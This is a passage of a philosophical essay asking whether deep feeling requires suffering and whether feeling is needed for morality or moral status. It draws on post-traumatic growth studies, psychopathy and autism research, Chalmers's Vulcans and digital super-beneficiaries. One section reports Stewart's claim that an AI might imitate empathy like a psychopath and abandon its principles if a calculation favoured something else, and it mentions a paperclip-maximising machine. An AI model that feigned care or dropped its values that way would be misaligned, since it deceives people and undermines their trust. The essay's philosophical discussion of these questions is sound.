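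The claim that nobody could feel joy without earlier sorrow seems false. Plato observes in the *Republic* that a pleasant smell can delight people who weren't in discomfort beforehand. It is more plausible that nobody could recognise joy without something to compare it with, but that could be calm or a milder pleasure. For example, someone who had eaten only sweet things could still tell that honey is sweeter than a carrot.

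Mendonça thinks that people understand emotional depth only through the contrast between deep feelings and superficial ones. A parent who ignores a child's tantrum about something trivial, but listens when the child is angry about an injustice, is teaching this contrast. The contrast requires some shallow feelings, but they needn't be painful.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about human psychology. People get used to comfort, and soup tastes better after a cold day outdoors. But these examples mostly show that contrast makes pleasure more intense. A man who recovers from a long illness may come to see how much his daily walk with his wife matters to him, which is closer to depth of feeling, but a false alarm at the hospital might have taught him the same thing without the long illness.

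### Hardship and character

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche mocked people who want to abolish suffering. He held that the discipline of great suffering has produced everything that has raised humanity so far, including whatever depth the soul has. He thought each person is both raw material and the sculptor who works on it, and that pity for the material would stop the work because the material has to suffer under the hammer.

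Nietzsche doesn't compare people who suffered greatly with similar people who didn't. He also assumes what he needs to show when he compares shaping a person to sculpture. Sculptors have to cut or hammer their material, but gardeners shape living things, and do much of that work with water and good soil.

The theologian John Hick used a similar idea to explain why God would allow suffering. In his "soul-making" theodicy, people develop morally and spiritually by facing hardship. In the extract *John Hick on soul-making*, he imagines a paradise where nobody could come to harm. This paradise would have no stable laws for science to discover, and people would drift through life as if in a dream. Courage would have no point without danger, and people could not form the ideas of kindness, generosity or unselfishness.

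Hick is right that courage requires danger, and compassion also requires someone to be in trouble. But people in his paradise might still enjoy each other's company or feel tenderness. His argument also requires only that harm is possible, since a firefighter can be brave for thirty years without being hurt.

Hick did not think that deep feeling needs continuing hardship either. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he describes the Christian hope that soul-making will end in a life of "exultant and blissful happiness". If people in that life still love each other deeply, hardship matters only to how they developed that ability. Hardship doesn't seem necessary even for that. If a man came into existence this morning with all the concerns and apparent memories of a 60-year-old widower, he would presumably grieve just as the widower does.

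### What happens to people after hardship

People might still usually learn to feel deeply through hardship. The closest research is on post-traumatic growth, a term the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun introduced in 1996 for positive change after a terrible experience. On their questionnaire, people rate how much they have changed in their relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review in which 58% to 83% of participants reported growth. Defenders of the idea regard this as real change that can happen alongside pain (Senol-Durak, Di Tella and Romeo, 2023, *Post-traumatic growth*).

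The questionnaire is very difficult to answer accurately. A woman who has survived a flood has to judge how close she is to her friends now, remember how close she was before, and decide how much of the difference is due to the flood. If she would have rated the closeness at 7 before the flood and rates it at 6 now, but remembers it as a 5, she will report growth even though she has become less close to her friends. According to Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth*, some researchers at a 2022 conference called the findings on growth "largely illusory".

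Better studies measure people before and after the event. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, did this with 64 students who went through a trauma during a university term. The growth students reported on the standard questionnaire was not significantly related to their measured change. But when they rated how they had been doing at the start of term, the change implied by those ratings did match the measured change. So people may remember their past selves fairly well, and the problem may be asking them how much a trauma has changed them.

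Corman, Rubio and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes*, followed patients in France who had stem-cell transplants, mostly for blood cancers. The table shows their average scores in hospital and five months later, and how many patients changed by more than measurement error would explain.

| Measure | In hospital | Five months later | Clear increase | Clear decrease |
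|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to others | 5.81 | 5.35 | 8.5% | 33.8% |
| Personal growth | 4.67 | 4.53 | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| Personal strengths | 3.86 | 3.70 | 10.0% | 28.6% |
| Spirituality | 4.80 | 4.16 | 17.4% | 43.5% |
| Satisfaction with life | 5.40 | 4.92 | 8.6% | 32.9% |
| Average of all five | 4.90 | 4.52 | 5.6% | 40.8% |

Far more patients declined than grew, and the growth they reported correlated only weakly (0.25) with the change in their scores. But of the 187 patients who completed the first questionnaire, only 91 completed the last one, and 30 had died. The patients also gave their first scores in the week after the transplant, typically years after their diagnosis, so any growth caused by having cancer could already have happened. Five months may also be too soon to see further growth.

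*No pain, no gain* (2019) surveyed 412 bereaved adults twice, six months apart. In the first survey, people with moderate symptoms of grief, depression or anxiety reported the most growth. But the severity of people's symptoms in that survey didn't predict how much growth they reported six months later. If suffering produced growth, one might expect people who suffered more to report more growth later, at least up to a point.

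The largest study of change over time, a meta-analysis by Mangelsdorf and colleagues, combined 122 studies with 98,436 participants. It excluded studies that only asked people how much they thought they had changed. People's self-esteem, relationships and sense of control over their lives tended to improve after bad events, but also after good ones, such as having a child. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events had a stronger effect, and no growth in spirituality or in the sense that life has meaning. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who had been through the event changed no more than people who hadn't, so some of the improvement may come with age.

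People who report growth after bad events also tend to report it after good ones. *What makes a thriver?* found correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between the two. Some people may learn from whatever happens to them, or they may just like to describe their lives as a story of progress.

This evidence counts strongly against the popular belief that suffering usually improves people, but less against the idea that it deepens feeling, because self-esteem and life satisfaction don't measure depth. A bereaved man might be less satisfied with life but care more about his remaining friends. The averages could also hide a few people whom suffering changed profoundly, and Nietzsche was more interested in exceptional people than in the average.

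### Love and the possibility of loss

In *Brave New World*, as John's mother is dying, a group of children comes to the ward to learn that death is nothing to worry about. A nurse keeps them happy with chocolate éclairs. The children aren't upset, because they have learned that no individual matters very much.

Pugmire's theory helps explain what is wrong here. In a passage that Mendonça quotes, he argues that the feelings that suit a shallow life or world will be shallow too. He also criticizes the modern wish to avoid all discomfort. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his complaint that the princess needs more and more mattresses to protect her from the pea, and that the result will be a life that is "anodyne, and long". But a world without danger needn't be shallow in his sense, because it could still contain music, friendship and children, which the rulers in Huxley's novel removed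 or made trivial.

Grief by definition requires loss, or at least the belief that one has lost something, but love doesn't. In the *Iliad*, the goddess Thetis can't die, but she grieves bitterly because her son Achilles will. Her own safety doesn't make her love shallow. If Achilles had been immortal too, and Thetis had known it, she would have had nothing to fear, but she could still have delighted in him and arranged her life around him. She would also still have been heartbroken if she had somehow lost him. If the depth of a feeling is how far it is bound up with everything else a person cares about, her love seems deep in this case too.

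Harry Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005) explains caring without mentioning loss. It contrasts caring with an idle wish to flick away a crumb. A person wouldn't mind if that wish disappeared, but someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it and feels that she has failed in some way if she neglects it. Loving someone partly means treating the fact that an act would do them good as an especially strong reason to do it. A person could do all this for someone who was never in danger.

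In people, though, love and fear of loss nearly always go together, because everyone they love is mortal. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2015) suggests that vulnerability has shaped human thought as well, writing that "we are smart because we hurt". People have fragile bodies, live in dangerous societies and know that they will die, so their brains work constantly to avoid nasty surprises. He asks whether artificial intelligence would also need fragile hardware and an insecure environment before its thoughts could matter to it.

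Metzinger leaves this open, but his analysis of suffering suggests that the link isn't necessary. He says a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, has negative states that it experiences as its own, and can't distance itself from them because they seem undeniably real. He also says we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings that do not suffer. Such a being would lack concerns that come from pain, but it might still have concerns that come from enjoyment. His remark is also about what made humans intelligent, and something can be important in producing an ability without being part of it, as hunger probably was in making people good at cooking.

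### Attachments that conflict

Someone who cares deeply about several things will probably have to choose between them at some point. Suppose any two of a woman's attachments have a 10% chance of seriously conflicting in a given year. Her chance of at least one such conflict that year rises from 10% with two attachments to about 65% with five, because five attachments form ten pairs (assuming the pairs are independent).

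The philosopher Bernard Williams thought conflicts like these can leave regret even after the right choice. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus' play has to sacrifice his daughter so his fleet can sail to Troy. As Fives (2024) explains in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, Williams considered this a real moral conflict, in which Agamemnon would have done wrong whatever he chose.

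Some philosophers think such conflicts are impossible, because they seem to lead to a contradiction. Suppose a surgeon ought to be at her son's wedding and also ought to stay with a patient.

1. If she ought to do each of these things, she ought to do both.
2. If she ought to do both, she can do both.
3. She can't do both.

Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, reports that Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting the rule behind the first step altogether. Beirlaen would keep the rule when a person can do both things. On either view, the surgeon can have two real obligations, and her regret about missing the wedding need not mean she is confused.

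According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams also thought that rational people must regard conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable, but needn't regard moral conflicts that way. If the surgeon finds out that the wedding is on Saturday, she has no reason to go on half-believing that it is on Sunday, but if she decides to stay with her patient, her son's wedding still matters as much as it did before.

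Fives replies that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that stronger reasons outweighed. This is a fair point, since few people who choose the better of two restaurants regret missing the other. The missing step may be how much the person cares. The surgeon feels regret because she loves her son. But then her regret is evidence of a love she already had, and she would have loved him just as deeply if the patient had recovered on Friday. Williams himself stressed that moral conflict depends on circumstances.

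Frankfurt thinks people are better off without one kind of conflict, ambivalence, which he has described as a disease of the will. He calls people wholehearted when they fully accept the motives they act on. Wholehearted people can still have unwelcome desires. Frankfurt imagines suddenly having a desire to kill the son he loves. He rejects the desire completely, so it isn't something he really wants and gives him no reason to act. The surgeon can also be wholehearted, sure that she should stay with her patient, and still cry about the wedding on her way home.

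Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, say a person is ambivalent about an option if she both wants it and wants not to have it, and doesn't judge either outcome to be better. A recovering addict who craves a drug but is sure he shouldn't take it is conflicted but not ambivalent. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be ambivalent if she longs to raise one but also wants to keep her freedom and worries about what kind of life the child would have.

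Feldman and Hazlett argue that her ambivalence is appropriate. Unlike a proposition, which can't be both true and false, an event can be good in one way and bad in another. If it is fitting to want whatever is good, it can be fitting both to want to have a child and to want not to. Justin Coates similarly argues in *In Praise of Ambivalence* that the ability to understand what matters often makes people ambivalent, so ambivalence isn't a defect.

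Pugmire disagrees, because he thinks the heart is indivisible. He argues that nobody can both do something and not do it, so opposed feelings can't both be settled parts of a person. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Plato started from the same observation and concluded that the soul has several parts. The critic adds that emotions are at most tendencies to act, and a person can have opposite tendencies as long as he doesn't have to act on both at once. A man can love and resent his father for decades. If both feelings affect nearly everything he does, then both are deep by the test of how much of someone's life a feeling affects.

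Ambivalence is compatible with deep feeling and is sometimes a sensible response to having more than one good thing to care about. Beggs argues in *The Moral Virtue of Doublemindedness* that people can learn to act well while still morally conflicted, and that this skill is consistent with being wholehearted. But deep feeling doesn't require ambivalence. A woman who has never doubted that she wants children may love hers as much as one who agonised for years.

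Frankfurt does connect love with the possibility of conflict. He thinks people can love only because they can step back from their own desires and approve or disapprove of them. The same ability lets them feel uncertain, dissatisfied and divided. If he is right, any being that can love must also be capable of inner conflict, even if it never experiences any.

But this may be too demanding. Frankfurt says small children and animals act on their strongest impulse and lack the inner depth that makes such reflection possible. A three-year-old whose mother has died probably can't reflect on his desires in this way, yet for years the loss may affect how he eats, sleeps, plays and trusts people. Reflection may let people love in a more considered way, but his grief seems deep without it.

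## Must a being feel in order to be moral, or to matter morally?

Whether a being can act morally and whether its interests count morally are separate questions, and feeling could be necessary for one but not the other. For example, a three-year-old's grief gives other people a strong reason to comfort him, although nobody yet expects him to be a responsible moral agent.

### Sentiment and reason

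Sentimentalists think morality depends on feeling. Hume wrote that morality is "more properly felt than judged of", and he explained moral feeling by sympathy, which passes emotions from one person to another. His friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith says we can't feel what our brother feels even when he is on the rack, so we imagine ourselves in his place. Smith thinks we approve of someone's anger or gratitude if an impartial spectator would share it.

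Smith knew how weak sympathy can be. He imagined a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man would say some sad things and then sleep soundly, but he wouldn't sleep at all if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger would horrify him. Smith thought that reason and conscience must restrain him, because benevolence is too weak to do so.

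A rationalist such as Kant would say that reason can do this without sympathy. If so, a being with no feelings could understand that it shouldn't sacrifice millions of people for its own convenience. Smith would answer that conscience is an imagined spectator whose approval people want, so it still depends on feeling.

### What psychopaths understand about morality

Psychopathic people offer a partial test of sentimentalism. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes them as prone to antisocial behaviour, with shallow emotions, little empathy and no ability to feel guilt. If moral judgement requires these feelings, psychopaths should be bad at it.

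*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some participants judged whether it was right to kill one person to save several. Others ranked the reasons that mattered most in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Psychopathy had a correlation of only 0.16 with unusual choices and 0.10 with less principled reasoning.

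Even these small figures may be too high, because the unpublished studies found almost no relation. However, all the dilemmas were hypothetical, and sacrificing one person to save several isn't clearly a moral mistake.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes another test, first used with children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. In a small study by Blair, psychopathic offenders tended to say that no violation would be acceptable, even with permission. They may have missed the distinction or been trying to look good.

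*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) made the second explanation less likely by giving 109 offenders a forced choice, so they gained nothing by condemning everything. Their overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. But someone could pass this test just by knowing what other people consider wrong.

Some evidence suggests that psychopaths have a narrower problem. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found in three studies that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about injuring them (*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*). A sentimentalist would expect this if psychopaths respond weakly to other people's fear. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that people with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable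 (*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*).

Psychopaths therefore seem to keep most of their moral competence and to lack mainly moral motivation. Sentimentalists can reply that these people only repeat others' verdicts. Marshall and colleagues quote an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* gives the example of a murderer who thought his victim had benefited by learning a hard lesson about life.

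Novelli suggests that if a machine could use moral language competently, that would be some evidence that it has feelings. Language models now use moral language fluently, but they learned it from people who have feelings, so their fluency is only weak evidence that they have feelings themselves.

Psychopaths are also only a partial test because they do have feelings. They enjoy excitement and dislike electric shocks, though they fear shocks less than other people do. The philosopher Larsen notes that one could read the findings on moral judgement as evidence against the theory that psychopathy is basically an emotional impairment. If that theory is wrong, we can learn little from psychopaths about whether moral judgement requires feeling.

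### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that moral agency doesn't require empathy. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are amoral.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but they are not amoral.
3. So a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopaths are amoral.

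Kennett's own explanation is that psychopaths lack what she calls reverence for reason. Many autistic people have it and care a great deal about acting on reasons that apply to everyone. She concludes that Kant was closer to the truth about moral agency than Hume. Her argument is about autistic people without severe intellectual or language impairments.

Bollard objects that "empathy" means two different things in the argument. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding with a suitable emotion. Autistic people often find the first difficult but seem to have the second. For example, a 14-year-old autistic boy called Jerry walked ten miles back to his hotel during a family trip. He didn't realise that his parents would be worried, but that doesn't mean he didn't care how they felt.

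In a study by Sigman and colleagues, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice. But when the distress was obvious enough to notice, they responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the others. In another study, autistic adults had trouble identifying the emotions of people in photographs, but reacted normally once the researchers told them what the emotions were.

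More recent research supports Bollard's objection. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* reports that autistic people on average have low cognitive empathy but intact or heightened affective empathy. But according to *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, two meta-analyses found that psychopaths have problems with both kinds, and slightly larger ones with affective empathy, so they may not be the exact opposites of autistic people.

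Kennett's argument still shows that people can be moral without being good at reading minds, but not that they can be moral without feeling anything for others. Bollard goes further and argues that affective empathy is a crucial part of autistic people's reverence for reason. A Kantian could point to Kant's grieving man, who still helps people after losing his sympathy for them. He clearly has moral motivation, but it is less clear whether he would have it if he had never felt anything for anyone.

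In *Kant emotion and autism*, Dineen (2018) warns Kantians not to give emotion too large a role when they answer critics who find Kant cold. A theory of moral education that requires the usual moral emotions could exclude people who have difficulty feeling them, including some autistic people. That risk is a good reason not to treat any particular emotional response as a test of character.

### Does ethics require a nervous system?

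In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that ethics requires a central nervous system that can suffer. He thinks people know murder is wrong because they have felt pain, fear and loss. On his account, an AI could describe suffering but never really understand it, so any ethics it developed would be unreliable. It might drop its principles "in a single processing cycle" if a calculation favoured something else. Stewart compares such an AI to a psychopath who imitates empathy to win people's trust.

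The comparison weakens Stewart's argument, because psychopaths have central nervous systems, so a nervous system is at most necessary for ethics, not sufficient. Stewart also relies on brain scans in which the areas normally involved in empathy were less active in psychopaths. But *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on one brain region that scientists have linked to psychopathy and found mostly no relation.

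People who can't feel pain provide a better test. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) studied 12 people born unable to feel pain. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without the victim's reaction. Those with more emotional empathy judged pain better. So feeling pain seems to help people understand it, but they can learn a lot about it in other ways. The participants did have other unpleasant feelings, so the study can't show what a being with no unpleasant feelings would understand.

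Stewart's worry about reliability applies to any mind that can change its goals, including a human one. An AI that cared about people would want to keep caring about them, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill. And if a machine without feelings could want paperclips enough to destroy the world for them, it could presumably want people to fare well just as strongly. Sentimentalists may deny that this would be real moral concern, but it would be much more reliable than the concern of someone whose pity depends on his mood.

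Vaidya (2024) questions whether a machine would need feelings to have emotions in *Can machines have emotions?*. He argues that anger is essentially a judgement, roughly that someone has deliberately done serious harm to you or someone close to you and deserves punishment. An angry person can use meditation and breathing exercises to slow her heart and get rid of the hot, tense feeling. If she is still angry afterwards, the feeling wasn't essential to her anger. A machine that could make the same judgement and act on it could therefore be angry too.

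An obvious objection is that she is no longer angry and only believes that someone wronged her. Vaidya replies that she still has her judgement and may act on it later. But long after her anger has gone, a woman may still believe that the man who burgled her deserved prison, and want him to serve his sentence. If Vaidya says she is still angry, he seems to be using the word in an unusual sense.

Even if Vaidya is right about anger, that doesn't help much with morality. A machine that could be angry but not compassionate would be a frightening judge, and Vaidya accepts that compassion, like sympathy and empathy, is essentially a feeling. Sentimentalists think these three emotions matter most.

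LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), describes an ideal moral judge as one who knows all the relevant facts, has no bias or disturbing passions, and vividly imagines how everyone involved feels. An unemotional AI might do better than people on all but the last of these. LaChat sees no reason in principle why an AI couldn't have empathy as well.

A being without feelings could probably know a great deal about right and wrong and reliably act well. Whether it would deserve moral credit depends on whether caring about someone requires feeling. If caring just means giving great weight to the person's good for its own sake, such a being might deserve it. A sentimentalist will say that this definition leaves out feeling, which is the most important part of caring.

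### Sentience and Vulcans

Many philosophers think that the capacity to feel gives a being moral status. Jeremy Bentham wrote of animals in 1789 that the question is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along a road does it no harm, because nothing that happens to the stone can affect its welfare. A mouse, however, has an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer.

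On this view, a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. Intelligence doesn't matter, so a brilliant machine with no experiences would have no moral status. Stewart requires more than sentience. He thinks deleting a conscious AI would not be immoral, partly because the AI couldn't understand the tragedy of death. But newborn babies can't understand it either, and killing them is plainly wrong.

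In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines conscious beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see colours and hear music, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. They still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan for a small convenience, and concludes that moral status requires consciousness but not the capacity for pleasure or pain.

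Someone who thinks moral worth requires sentience could object that readers can't help imagining the Vulcan minding its death. But suppose a Vulcan mathematician has worked on a proof for forty years, and someone burns the only copy for fun. She feels no disappointment and starts again. The person who burned it still seems to have wronged her, because she had chosen to spend her life on the proof.

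If her goals explain this, one might ask why she needs to be conscious. A chess program pursues a goal in some sense, and nobody wrongs it by switching it off during a game. Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that sufficiently developed agency might give a being moral status even without sentience. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is essential. The Vulcan example is a good reason to doubt that only sentient beings matter, though it doesn't settle whether consciousness is required. It also gives no reason to doubt that every sentient being matters. A newborn baby's pain matters a great deal, even though the baby has hardly any goals.

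### Does deeper feeling give greater status?

John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both which they prefer, and he believed they would choose the one that uses their higher abilities.

Nobody has been both Socrates and a pig, so the test can't compare their lives directly. Even if Socrates has better pleasures, it doesn't follow that he has higher moral status. His life may contain more that is worth having, but equal amounts of welfare still count equally for him and the pig.

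That principle of equal weight can lead to very unequal treatment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would apparently have to give the monsters everything.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom think such beings may become possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they describe "super-beneficiaries", which would be extremely efficient at turning resources into welfare. A digital mind might have more intense pleasures than any human, or need less to live on. It might also run faster than a human brain. At ten times the speed, it could fit ten hours of experience into one.

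Suppose Clara, a human, and Mira, a digital mind, share a computer that only one of them can use at a time. It is available for 22 hours a week. Clara gains 1 unit of welfare from each hour of use and Mira gains 10.

| Rule | Clara's hours | Mira's hours | Clara's welfare | Mira's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0 | 22 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| Equal time | 11 | 11 | 11 | 110 | 121 |
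| Equal welfare | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A utilitarian would give Mira all the time. Someone who thinks that Clara and Mira have equal status could give them equal time, because each has the same claim to the computer. But equal status could also support giving Clara 20 hours, so that both end up equally well off. So even if we believe in equal status, we can't work out how to share the computer until we decide what should be equal.

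The utilitarian answer is less extreme if each hour is worth less than the one before. Suppose each person's second hour is worth half as much as her first, her third is worth a third as much as her first, and so on. Mira's twentieth hour is then worth 0.5 units, the same as Clara's second, so the greatest total comes from giving Mira 20 hours and Clara 2.

None of this requires Mira to have higher moral status. If her status were also ten times Clara's, each of her hours would count for 100 units instead of 10. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than equally large human interests. A greater capacity for welfare is not by itself a reason to give someone's interests this extra weight. If Mira has an agonising headache and Clara a mild one, Mira should get the only painkiller because she is in more pain, and Clara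 can agree without thinking herself inferior.

### Do more intelligent beings feel more?

Mill thought a being with higher abilities could probably suffer more acutely, and certainly in more ways. Intelligence makes some kinds of suffering possible. A woman who learns she has a fatal illness may dread it for months and grieve that she won't see her children grow up, whereas a dog with the same disease suffers only from the symptoms. Intelligence also allows pleasures such as understanding a proof or looking forward to a friend's visit.

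These examples are better evidence that intelligence allows deep feeling than that it makes feeling more intense. A mind that can remember and plan can connect its feelings to more things. But intelligence isn't enough for depth. Psychopaths are about as intelligent as other people but have shallow emotions, and Chalmers's Vulcans could be geniuses without having any pleasant or painful feelings.

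Understanding can also reduce suffering. A patient who knows that an injection will hurt for only a second may hardly mind it, but a cat at the vet can't know when the pain will stop. Singer makes a similar point about wild animals, which can't tell an attempt to capture them from an attempt to kill them. Richard Dawkins has suggested that less intelligent animals might need more intense pain to learn the same lesson. This is speculative, and a mild pain might be enough to teach a simple animal. Still, evolution gives us no clear reason to expect more intelligent animals to feel more intense pain.

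Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to compare species. Bob Fischer and colleagues estimated each animal's welfare range, meaning the difference between the best and worst it can feel at a given time. They looked for evidence of about 90 traits, including responses to painkillers, signs of anxiety and the ability to plan, and combined the results in several ways. On a scale where humans are 1, their middle estimates in 2023 were about 0.5 for pigs, 0.3 for chickens and 0.07 for honeybees.

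The estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range for chickens ran from 0.002 to 0.87, so a chicken's best and worst experiences might be almost as extreme as a person's or hardly matter at all. The method also partly assumes Mill's view, because some of the traits it counts are mental abilities. An animal with more of them gets a higher score, although nobody has shown that being able to plan makes a broken leg hurt more. The estimates are useful for deciding how to help animals when one has to guess, but weak evidence that intelligence increases feeling.

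### Would this rank people too?

People also differ in how deeply they feel. If moral status grew with depth of feeling, a man numbed by depression would count for less than his cheerful sister, and a newborn for less than either, which most people find unacceptable.

Tying moral worth to emotional depth would also be easy to abuse. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, wrote of Black people that "their griefs are transient". He was in no position to know, and he had an obvious motive for believing it. Such beliefs have lasted. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors in America accepted at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted such claims also rated a Black patient's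 pain lower.

One reply is that status depends on passing a threshold. John Rawls compared moral equality to being inside a circle, where all points are equally inside, however close they are to the centre. If any capacity for feeling is enough, the numb man, his sister and the newborn all have equal status, but so does a chicken. A higher threshold could exclude the chicken, but might also exclude the newborn. It is also hard to explain why differences in feeling should matter so much below the threshold and not at all above it.

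Kagan accepts that moral status comes in degrees, but suggests that workable moral rules would use only a few broad levels, because people can't measure the relevant abilities accurately. Nearly all humans would then share a level. This is sensible as a policy, and Jefferson's example supports it. But it makes human equality depend partly on our inability to measure these abilities. If we could measure depth of feeling perfectly, we would seem to have a reason to rank people.

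Another possibility is to give all sentient beings equal status and weigh their interests by size. The depressed man would then matter as much as his sister, and relieving his depression might be more urgent than anything she needs. However, Amartya Sen pointed out in *Equality of What?* (1979) that a utilitarian might still treat such people badly. He compared a disabled man with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much enjoyment from any income. To maximise total welfare, a utilitarian would give more money to the pleasure-wizard, even though the disabled man is already worse off. Clara has the same complaint when Mira gets the computer.

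Avoiding this result requires a further principle, such as giving priority to whoever is worse off. That would protect the depressed man from losing his share to people who enjoy life more. It would also protect Clara from Mira, even if we accept that Mira enjoys the computer ten times as much.
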